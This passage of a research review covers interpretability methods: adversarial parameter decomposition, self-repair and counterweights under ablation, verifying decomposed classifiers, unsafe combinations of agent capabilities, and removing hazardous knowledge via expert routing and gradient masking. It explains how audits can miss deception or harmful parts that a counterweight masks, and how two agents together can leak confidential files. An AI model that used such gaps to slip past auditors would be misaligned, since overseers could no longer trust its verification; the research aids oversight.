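A matrix that can stretch and shear hundreds of dimensions is so flexible that training it to separate two functions might create a separation the network itself never had. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this.

They tried the method on tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the best settings, the score never exceeded 0.052. The 0.47 for unrelated tasks is also the best result across settings, so the comparison is fair, although a setting fixed in advance might have scored lower. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, compared with 0.26 for maps trained on the real answers. Shuffling the style and content labels for Swin-Base brought both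 ratios back to about 1. They also tried to separate the exact content of an image from the category of digit it showed. The search failed, as expected, because the content determines the category.

These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the modules. But the search can find only functions that someone has named in advance and can illustrate with matched examples, so it would miss a capability that nobody thought to look for. In the motion and colour networks, both tasks also relied on parts of the network outside the two modules, since removing the residual block cut accuracy on both from 87% to 72%. Nobody yet knows whether the approach works for more than two functions at once.

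### Splitting weights into rank-one pieces

Adversarial parameter decomposition needs no list of functions. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and their collaborators introduced it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It divides a network's weights instead of its activity, and a module here is one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. Each piece has a read direction v and a write direction u. It measures how far the input points along v and adds that multiple of u to the output. The whole matrix is a sum of such pieces:

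W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method handle computations in superposition.

But every matrix of rank two or more has infinitely many divisions of this kind. The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, returns its input unchanged. It is the sum of a piece that copies the first neuron and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece that copies the input's component along (1, 1) and a piece that copies its component along (1, −1). The weights alone give no reason to prefer either division. However, if every input points along (1, 1) or (1, −1), each input uses only one piece of the second division but both pieces of the first.

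The Goodfire method chooses between divisions by training the pieces to have four properties:

- Parameter faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the needed pieces produce the right output whether the other pieces are on, off or partly on.
- Simplicity: each piece contains as little machinery as possible. Limiting pieces to rank one achieves part of this, and a penalty on pieces that are needed very often discourages the method from merging two unrelated jobs.

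A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how much the model needs each piece at each token. A fully needed piece has to stay on, and an unneeded one can take any setting.

### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

A decomposition can pass a test that switches off all the unneeded pieces together and checks that the output stays the same, yet have no connection to how the model works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example in which someone invents a separate piece for each training text, designs it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and marks it as the only piece needed there. This lookup table would pass, but it would fail a test that allows other pieces to stay on, because the invented pieces interfere with each other. The easier test can also miss two pieces that cancel each other out, since removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing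 only one changes it.

The stricter test also lets an analyst combine explanations. Suppose one set of pieces explains the model's behaviour on one sentence and another set explains its behaviour on a second. With both sets switched on, the model should still give the right output on each sentence, because the test already covers cases where extra pieces are on. An analyst could then start with single sentences, move on to whole behaviours such as closing brackets, and work towards an account of the entire model, though combining safety verdicts on the parts is a separate problem.

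Nobody can test every combination, because even 200 unneeded pieces can be switched on and off in about 10⁶⁰ ways, before counting partial settings. An earlier method therefore sampled settings at random. Christensen and Smith (2025) used a version of it in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* to decompose GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found pieces that were active only on one athlete's name. Suppressing these pieces in the original model made it much less likely to produce that athlete's sport and had little effect on other examples. After the golf edit, the model still produced "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected only one direction of the association. Christensen and Smith also warn that when a decomposition covers only a few texts, training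 can create new computations in the unused pieces, so that the result no longer describes the original model.

Random settings rarely include the most damaging ones. When the Goodfire team trained a decomposition with random settings alone, an optimiser could find settings of the supposedly unneeded pieces that made the decomposition's predictions worse than random guessing. The new method therefore includes such an optimiser, called an adversary, in training. It searches for the settings that change the output most, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

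### Results for a small language model

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) were needed at each token. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the limit they chose.

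A person can describe what many of the pieces do. One responds to the word "it", for example, and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The needed pieces don't capture everything the model does, though. With only those pieces switched on, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

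In the attention layers, the pieces cut across heads. One head in the second layer directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". The decomposition attributed this behaviour to a pair of pieces with substantial weight in several heads. Removing one piece of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other pieces of the same kind had no visible effect. An analyst who treats each head as a module would therefore split one computation across several modules.

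In a study of a single sentence, the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of pieces that would produce this prediction with everything else switched off, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. These six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when an adversary could turn other pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. An explanation based only on those six would seem convincing while covering a small part of the computation.

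The researchers also edited the model by hand. They took a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". For comparison, they fine-tuned the same layer. Fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples was better on both counts. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that one piece can be understood well enough to predict what changing it will do, but not that such pieces exist for most behaviours.

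The decomposition's main weakness is that it withstands only a limited attack. The researchers used KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions are identical, to measure how far the adversary could push the model's predictions from the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of pieces that the method labels unneeded can therefore still severely disrupt the output.

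However, complete robustness may be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, inactive computations each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could remove all the interference of one sign, leaving the rest uncancelled, and so break a decomposition that is accurate for any practical purpose. The researchers have no fully satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest protecting against the ablations that someone might realistically perform. This standard is sensible for explaining or editing a model, but it leaves open whether explanations of many separate inputs would add up to an account of the whole model.

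### A method for larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses a model's activity to narrow down the possible divisions of its weights. The method learns features in the activity and rank-one pieces of the weights at the same time, and pairs them one to one. A piece is on only when its feature is present, so the feature describes when the model uses that piece. The method trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the weight matrix itself. In deep networks, this gives a more direct training signal than the Goodfire method, which judges the pieces by the output of the whole model.

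Cao and colleagues tested one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model judge four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, for pieces from the adversarial method. Their pieces were also less redundant. The average overlap between the tokens on which two pieces were active was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for the adversarial method.

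This comparison doesn't show that the newer method explains large models better. The adversarial method needs careful tuning for each model, so a poor result from a rival team may be weak evidence of what it can do. More importantly, Cao and colleagues left out two of Goodfire's requirements because adding them had mixed or negative effects on their results. These were that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Without the second requirement, there is no particular reason to expect explanations of separate inputs to fit together. Their method has been applied to a model more than 100 times as large as Goodfire's, but only to a single matrix and with a weaker test of faithfulness.

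### Can people interpret a model module by module?

Interpreting a model in this way requires parts that an analyst can isolate on each input. These parts can share neurons, extend across attention heads, and be active in different combinations on different inputs, so they don't have to be clusters of neurons. Low clusterability therefore doesn't rule them out, as the two-neuron example shows. The Goodfire results are direct evidence that a language model can have parts of the right kind, since the model needs only about 2% of them at a time and many have a recognisable function.

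The number of parts is still a serious obstacle. An average token needs 205 pieces, which form 20,910 pairs that might interact. Even for the single word "her", the researchers traced two main pathways through the 150 pieces and did not try to explain the rest. Automation can help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the 10,000 most frequently active pieces, although the researchers noticed that several labels missed part of what a piece does. Understanding the model also requires knowing how the pieces combine. The diagrams in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* show how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule for combining them, so nobody could use the diagrams to predict the model's output without running it.

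The parts may not be unique, either. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, whole pieces had an average similarity of 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained pieces but far from agreement. The researchers suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. Two of them could both be correct, like Parnas's two divisions of one program, and either might explain how the model chooses a pronoun. The ambiguity matters more for a claim that something is absent. A computation that forms one recognisable piece in one decomposition might be scattered over many unremarkable pieces in another, so failing to find a deceptive piece in one decomposition would be weak evidence that the model does not deceive.

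The 67-million-parameter model is also about 1,800 times smaller than the largest model in which Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, and it has few of the capabilities that make current systems a concern. For now, module-by-module interpretation is a promising way to explain particular behaviours in small models, but it has not fully explained even one such model. A stronger case would need a decomposition of every layer of a capable model that remains accurate when an adversary chooses the ablations.

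## Whether checks on parts add up to a check on the whole

Even with a complete list of a model's parts, an auditor would still have to infer a verdict on the whole model from verdicts on the parts. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, describe the goal as a chain of verification that starts with the hardware and works upwards. They concede that current methods can't support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

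*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* similarly suggests that engineers could verify relatively independent modules of a neural network in isolation. The researchers gave each neuron a position, penalised connections between distant neurons, and trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons to steer an agent around a small grid. Separate modules formed for separate axes of movement. In the clearest cases, disabling a module reduced moves along its axis by 83% to 95%. Training this way lowered the agent's success rate by 0.8% to 12.5%, depending on the task. The researchers did not verify any of the modules.

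Their tasks show why that step is hard. In two of the three, the agent had to avoid moving obstacles. A step left hits an obstacle only if the obstacle is close by on the left and in the same row. A module that receives only horizontal positions can't tell which row an obstacle is in, so no check on that module alone could establish that the agent avoids collisions. Under the strongest penalties, the modules in these tasks became fully independent, and the networks came to rely more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles.

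### What removing a part measures

Ablation is easiest to interpret when removing one part leaves the rest of the network's behavior unchanged, but often the rest changes too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that would have trained them to work with parts missing. The same experiments suggested that layers are fairly loosely coupled, since removing one affected only a few later ones. Loose coupling therefore doesn't rule out compensation.

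Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a language model compensates when a single attention head is removed, which they call self-repair. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a head's direct effect is the amount it adds by itself to the correct token's logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across several families of models on ordinary training text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

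Self-repair happens partly because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed.

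That second mechanism differs from a backup, although the two can look identical under ablation. Suppose an early part adds 1 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A backup might add 0.7 only when the early part's signal is missing, or a counterweight might always subtract 0.7 times that signal.

| Condition | Logit with a dormant backup | Logit with a counterweight |
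|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1 | 0.3 |
| Early part at half strength | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Early part removed | 0.7 | 0 |
| Later part removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing the early part reduces performance by 0.3 in both columns. Weakening it by half reduces performance by 0.5 with the backup and by 0.15 with the counterweight, so a graded intervention can distinguish the two.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to various doses, written λ. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation from the partner statement,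 and 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much each of 81 later parts supported the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

support = own contribution + γλ

A part with a negative γ is called a counterweight because it opposes the signal from the early neurons. Of the 81 parts, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the support at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each part's range, which is more consistent with a steady response than a sudden switch. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

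A part that follows the straight line can still look dormant. If its own contribution is 0.7 and its γ is −0.7, its support is zero in the intact network and rises to 0.7 when the signal is removed. The evidence is also narrow. Nearly all of it comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected parts whose outputs were tied to words such as "truth" and "lie". When they tried the sentence about Mary, John and the shop on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all seven as counterweights.

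*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same kind of sentence, separates the contributions. The researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL that help to retrieve the right name, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the loss. Only about a third of this (0.32) came from known counterweights, heads that lower the score of whichever name the model is about to produce. Another 0.51 came from the net change in all the other heads and perceptrons, and the remainder came from rescaling. The 0.51 may include counterweights that the researchers did not classify as such, so it isn't a measure of true backups.

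Gupta and colleagues also found that repair shrinks as models get larger. They compared Pythia models after the same amount of damage, 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered all of it, while the model with 12 billion was left with 0.38 logits of harm. Counterweights were much weaker in the larger model before the damage, so there was less opposition to release. A second family of models showed the same trend. Ablation may therefore mislead less in large models, though these results come from one task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

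### Judging a part by its removal

An auditor who removes a network's parts one at a time can misjudge both a main part and its dormant backup. The main part looks unimportant because the backup takes over when it is removed, and the backup looks irrelevant because it is inactive until then. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Removing the three main heads that supply the name changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing those heads together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

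Gong and colleagues also prove that this blind spot can remain even when the measurements are done well. They construct a network in which a perfectly dormant backup and a useless part have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed, so no score computed from those measurements, taken one part at a time on the intact network, can distinguish the two.

Their remedy is to remove the main parts first and then look for parts whose removal matters more than it did before. This identified the backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.60 for removing each head on its own. The method takes only a few runs per candidate, but the auditor has to know which parts to remove first. When the researchers began with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore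 487,344 possible sets of three, and an auditor of a poorly understood behaviour may not know which set to remove first.

Counterweights are easier to find because they are already active in the intact model. But removing a part shows only its effect combined with its counterweight's, so a part that pushes strongly towards a harmful answer may appear nearly harmless because another part cancels most of the push. If fine-tuning, compression or an unusual input then weakens the counterweight, more of the push reaches the output. In the table above, removing the counterweight raises the logit from 0.3 to 1. An auditor who had certified the early part because removing it had little effect would have been relying on the counterweight to stay intact.

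The size of an ablation also matters, and standard methods don't control it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that 2 is neutral. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves it past the value for "false", to a dose of −2 (twice the original signal, with the sign reversed). On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of 2, doubling the signal it was meant to remove. Replacing activations with their average usually brings them closer to neutral, but Ahmad and colleagues show that the dose still varies between pairs of statements.

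This partly explains why Han and colleagues did so much more damage with misleading values than with average ones. A misleading value is a dose of −1 and an average one is near 0, so the misleading value changes the activation about twice as much.

Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers can tolerate some of this distortion when they only want to know which parts matter, because a few parts matter far more than the rest. Auditors have less room for error. A small loss when a part is removed doesn't show that the part does little, or that it is weakly coupled to the other parts. Letting an adversary choose which combinations of parts to ablate, as the Goodfire team did, is a better test, though not an exhaustive one.

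### Parts that match the whole only on average

An auditor could avoid ablation by splitting a model into smaller models, checking each one, and relying on their combined answers to match the original's. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test of when this is legitimate. They study classifiers and build one component for each class. Each component scores its own class, and the highest score wins. A network counts as decomposable if its components meet three conditions:

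- Agreement near decision boundaries: on the inputs where the original is closest to changing its answer, the combined components disagree with it at most 10% of the time. In practice, these are the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest scores.
- Limited overlap: for any two components, the units they share make up at most half of the units that either one uses.
- Reduction: each component is at least 30% smaller than the original network.

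The focus on boundaries matters because components can fail there and still have high overall agreement with the original. If they disagreed with it on 21% of the inputs near boundaries and on none of the others, they would still agree on about 96% of all inputs. The other two conditions rule out the trivial solution of making every component a copy of the whole network.

To find the components, the researchers trained on-off switches for the network's neurons, much as Csordás and colleagues had done for individual weights. They included inputs almost exactly on a boundary. To make one, they altered an input until the network's answer changed, then repeatedly halved the distance between the two versions. They tested a small version of BERT, an older Google language model, on sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four (AG News). For comparison,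 they built components with Wanda, a standard pruning method.

| Task | How they chose each component | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Meets all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | trained switches | 5.2% | 0.36 | yes |
| AG News | trained switches | 21.3% | 0.40 | no |
| DBPedia-14 | trained switches, starting from the largest weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | no |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | no |
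| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | no |

Wanda's 14 components are almost the same subnetwork, so checking them separately would check nearly the same thing 14 times. Wanda's 1% disagreement would still look like the best result to anyone who measured only behaviour.

Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer called DeiT, failed in every configuration. Their components were distinct enough but disagreed with the original model too often near boundaries, and making them agree increased their overlap again. Lee and colleagues report these outcomes only as passes and failures. They conclude that decomposition preserves the boundaries of language models but not those of vision models, because vision models spread information about each class over shared features. They may be right, but their conclusion rests on a single success, and the same language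 model failed on the other text task with the same method.

Even in the successful case, an auditor's verdict on one component would have been a poor guide to the whole. That component, for one of the 14 categories, disagreed with the original on 51% of its inputs near boundaries, compared with 7% for the median component. The combined classifier still passed because the other components' scores made up for the bad one.

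Dividing a network into parts is attractive in practice because small networks are easier to verify than large ones. Lee and colleagues say that decomposition makes verification scale better, but they give no timings and list the link between decomposition and verification as future work. Fourteen components, each half the size of the original network, are together seven times as large as the original, so checking them all takes less computation only if the computation needed for verification grows faster than nearly the fourth power of a network's size. Exact methods can scale that steeply in the worst case, but many approximate ones do not.

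A proof about the components also applies to the original model only on inputs where the components and the model agree. They disagree on 5% of inputs near boundaries, and an attacker would look for those inputs. Deploying the verified components in place of the original model would make the proof cover the system people use. This might suit a classifier with 14 answers, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and one component for each would be impractical.

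### Safe parts that are dangerous together

Even if the auditor has solved all these problems and has separate parts with an accurate verdict on each, the whole can still be unsafe. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this in a simple model of AI agents that combine tools and skills. The model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules, and each rule makes a capability available to an agent that has certain others. Starting with the agent's initial capabilities, one applies every rule whose requirements are met, adds the resulting capabilities, and repeats until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the final set contains no forbidden capability.

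The smallest example has three capabilities. Let u₁ be the ability to read a company's confidential files, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the company, and f the forbidden ability to leak a secret. The only rule is that a system with both u₁ and u₂ also has f.

- An agent with u₁ alone can't apply the rule, so its final set is {u₁}, which is safe.
- An agent with u₂ alone can't apply it either, so its final set is {u₂}, which is also safe.
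- Two agents that work together have both, the rule applies, and their final set is {u₁, u₂, f}.

The failure can occur only because some rules need several capabilities together. If every rule needed only one, anything the combined agents could reach would already be within reach of one of them, and separate checks would be enough. Spera acknowledges that the logic is old and that security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine harmless permissions. The theorem is useful because it shows that checking each agent more carefully can't help, since neither agent has a fault to find.

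Spera examined 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one joint dependency, a step that needed several capabilities at once (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic procedure identified most of the ToolBench cases, and people checked a tenth of them. Nearly all of these dependencies are presumably harmless, like needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, so the figure doesn't measure how much tool use is unsafe. But it suggests that an auditor can't dismiss joint dependencies as rare.

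Spera supplies most of a good reply to the theorem. If the auditor knows the rules, working out everything a combination of agents can reach takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rulebook. The auditor can also list in advance the minimal unsafe sets, which are dangerous combinations of capabilities that become safe if any one is removed. A group of agents is then unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. In the example, the only such set is {u₁, u₂}, and a company could prevent that combination by never giving both permissions to agents that can communicate.

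The list of minimal unsafe sets may be long. If a forbidden outcome needs 20 ingredients and there are two ways to get each, there are more than a million such sets. Spera also classes testing whether a given set is minimal as computationally hard, but this appears to be a mistake, since one can remove each member in turn and recompute what the rest can reach. The difficulty comes from the number of sets, and an auditor who wants to check one particular combination doesn't need the list.

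A more serious limit is that the reply requires a complete and correct rulebook, which nobody has for the inside of a monolithic model. Software tools with documented interfaces come close to providing one, but even there a rule can depend on surroundings that change. For example, Song and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but might not be among other self-driving cars, which behave differently.

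Spera's model is also easier to audit than a neural network, because combining parts in it never removes a capability. An unsafe part always makes the whole unsafe, so finding one is enough to reject the whole. In a network, another part may counteract a harmful one, just as a filter can make a system safe even though the text generator inside it is unsafe. Finding an unsafe part therefore doesn't settle whether the network is safe either, unless the auditor knows how the parts interact.

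### What perfect modularity would leave unsolved

Some of these difficulties come from weak modularity and would fade in a more modular network. One is disagreement near boundaries. If a network consisted of separate parts, an auditor could take it apart and reassemble it without changing any of its answers. Another is counterweights, since a part can cancel a signal only if the signal, or something that varies with it, reaches that part.

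Even a perfectly modular system can contain backups. An aircraft may have two hydraulic systems that share no parts, and switching one off while the other works reveals little about how much the aircraft needs it. The duplicate adders in small arithmetic networks were nearly as separate. An aircraft inspector can find the spare in a design document, which a trained network lacks.

Greater modularity would not remove any of the dangerous combinations. The agents that together leak a secret are already perfectly modular, since they share no capabilities, each has a clear job, and a single known rule connects them. Greater modularity would make the verdict on each agent more reliable, but both verdicts would still be "safe".

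Certifying a monolithic model by certifying its modules therefore has no sound basis at present. The verdicts on the parts are unreliable, the parts don't reproduce the whole exactly, and there is no rule for combining the verdicts. Training for modularity could ease the first two problems, but solving the third requires known interfaces. Engineers can write these for tools and permissions outside the model, but nobody can yet write them for the computation inside it. Checking parts is still useful for finding faults. It can also support guarantees for components with a fixed job and a documented interface, such as the software that controls which files an agent may open.

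## Restricting a model by removing parts

Removing a part successfully restricts a model only if the unwanted capability is gone, a little retraining doesn't bring it back, and the rest of the model still works.

Ordinary training rewards correct predictions regardless of which parts of the network produce them, so it doesn't aim to make those parts separable. In some small networks trained on arithmetic, removing the multiplication module also ruined addition. In language models, a behaviour can survive the removal of the part mainly responsible for it because other parts compensate, an effect called self-repair. Training language models for clusterability reduced the connections between clusters but hardly made the clusters more specialised.

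Developers can instead try unlearning, which usually means fine-tuning a trained model until it does badly on one subject. This tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly recover the unlearned knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods also fail when engineers compress a model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to save memory. Several research groups have therefore tried to separate such knowledge from the rest of the model during training.

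### How a mixture of experts routes tokens

Some large models already consist of many parts by design. In a mixture of experts, many small perceptrons, called experts, replace the single multilayer perceptron in a layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token:

1. The router gives every expert a score, based on the layer's input x for that token.
2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
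3. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up their results, each weighted by its probability: output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + pₖEₖ(x).

Many models also have shared experts that process every token. The design saves computation because most of the model is idle at any moment.

Experts don't usually divide the work by subject, although they look like ready-made modules. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that a standard model's router chose for them. The groups corresponded to kinds of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A text about viruses contains all of these, so its tokens scatter over many experts, and deleting one expert would slightly damage the model's performance on every subject. Training normally adds to the scattering by penalizing the model for using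 some experts more than others.

*GRIP* (2026) describes how unlearning can change which experts the router selects, even on text where the developer wanted no change in behavior. A capability could then seem to be gone when the router has only stopped sending tokens to the experts that carry it.

### Experts that group by subject

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO to make groups of experts specialise in subjects without anyone labelling the training text. They assumed that the tokens in one document usually share a subject. During training, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document, and the experts with the highest averages form that document's pool. The router then selects experts for each token only from that pool.

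Suppose a layer has six experts and uses two for each token. In an article about viruses, the word "the" might score highest on experts 1 and 5, so a standard model would use those. If the article's pool contains only experts 1, 2 and 3, the model has to use expert 1 and whichever of 2 and 3 scores higher. Over many documents, this pushes each expert towards the subjects whose pools include it.

The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token, on 1 trillion tokens. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 at a time. The full model performs about as well as a standard mixture of experts trained on the same text. It scores 42.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 42.4% for the standard model, but 12.0% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 13.9%. Its tokens group by subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews.

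To test the groups, Wang and colleagues took one subject at a time, kept the experts that the router favoured on a few sample questions, and deleted the rest. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point when they kept 25% of the experts, and by about 3 when they kept 12.5%. A standard mixture of experts lost about 10 and 15 points under the same cuts. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, a loss of 15 points would leave the standard model barely better than chance. EMO with 12.5% of its experts still scored 39.9%.

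This is good evidence of sufficiency, but restricting a model requires exclusivity. Wang and colleagues scored each reduced model only on the subject for which they had chosen its experts. They didn't report whether a model reduced to its history experts could still answer biology questions, or whether the full model could still answer them after losing its biology experts. The nearest evidence comes from MMLU's miscellaneous category, where reduced versions of an EMO model trained on less text did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers take this as a sign that the expert groups hold localised capabilities, but a worse result on a mixture of subjects doesn't show that a model has lost any one of them.

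The training method also gives little reason to expect that knowledge of a subject is found only in that subject's experts. To make the model work with any number of experts, the researchers drew each document's pool size at random, from 8 experts up to all 127 the router can choose from. The average pool therefore contained more than half of them, and nothing kept knowledge of biology out of experts used mainly for other subjects. The shared expert and the attention layers learned from every document. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts, such as those for gambling or biomedical knowledge, but only as future work.

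### Controlling which weights learn from which text

Exclusivity requires a training method that keeps unwanted knowledge out of the rest of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced one. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, and the gradient shows how to adjust that weight to improve the prediction. Gradient routing sets some of these gradients to zero, depending on the text, so that training on chosen text changes only a chosen region of the network. The whole network still computes the prediction.

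In their main experiment on hazardous knowledge, the researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". They routed the learning from these tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. At first, the deletion raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Its loss ended 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text than before the deletion.

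A rise of 0.18 in loss means that the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability on average, compared with 3% less on web text. The model had become worse at virology but still knew some of it. The loss still rose by 0.17 when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so the removal also made the model worse at predicting tokens they had not chosen.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this spread to an effect they call absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something useful about viruses, they also help with unlabelled virology text. Suppose a correct prediction needs an internal signal of 1 and the chosen neurons already supply 0.9. Only 0.1 is left to correct, so there is little pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

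Absorption matters because labels are never complete. The obvious alternative to gradient routing is data filtering, which deletes hazardous text before training, but any hazardous text the filter misses trains the whole model. When the researchers tried to remove a small model's ability to predict stories about forests, and labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did. It also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

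### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the larger of their two experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 perceptron neurons.
2. Sort the training text into unwanted, harmless and unlabelled.
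3. On unwanted text, run the whole network and compute every gradient, then set the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero. Only the part set aside learns.
4. On harmless text, switch off the part set aside, so that the rest learns to work without it.
5. On unlabelled text, train everything normally.
6. After training, set the weights in the part set aside to zero.

The earlier method blocked gradients at the neurons' activations, which disturbed the learning of other weights and still let some unwanted text change weights outside the chosen region. Blocking gradients at the weights avoids both problems.

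Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method works when some labels are missing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish from the model. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the leakage would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

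The model was somewhat worse at English than a model trained on filtered text. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it finished training about as good at English as the filtered-text model had been after 80% of its training.

In the larger experiment, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The labels were realistically poor, because each article had only one topic and many articles on medicine or chemistry contain biology. The researchers compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which deleted only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective gradient masking made the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the model did better than with the strict filter but worse than with the weak one. On general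 topics, it performed as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute.

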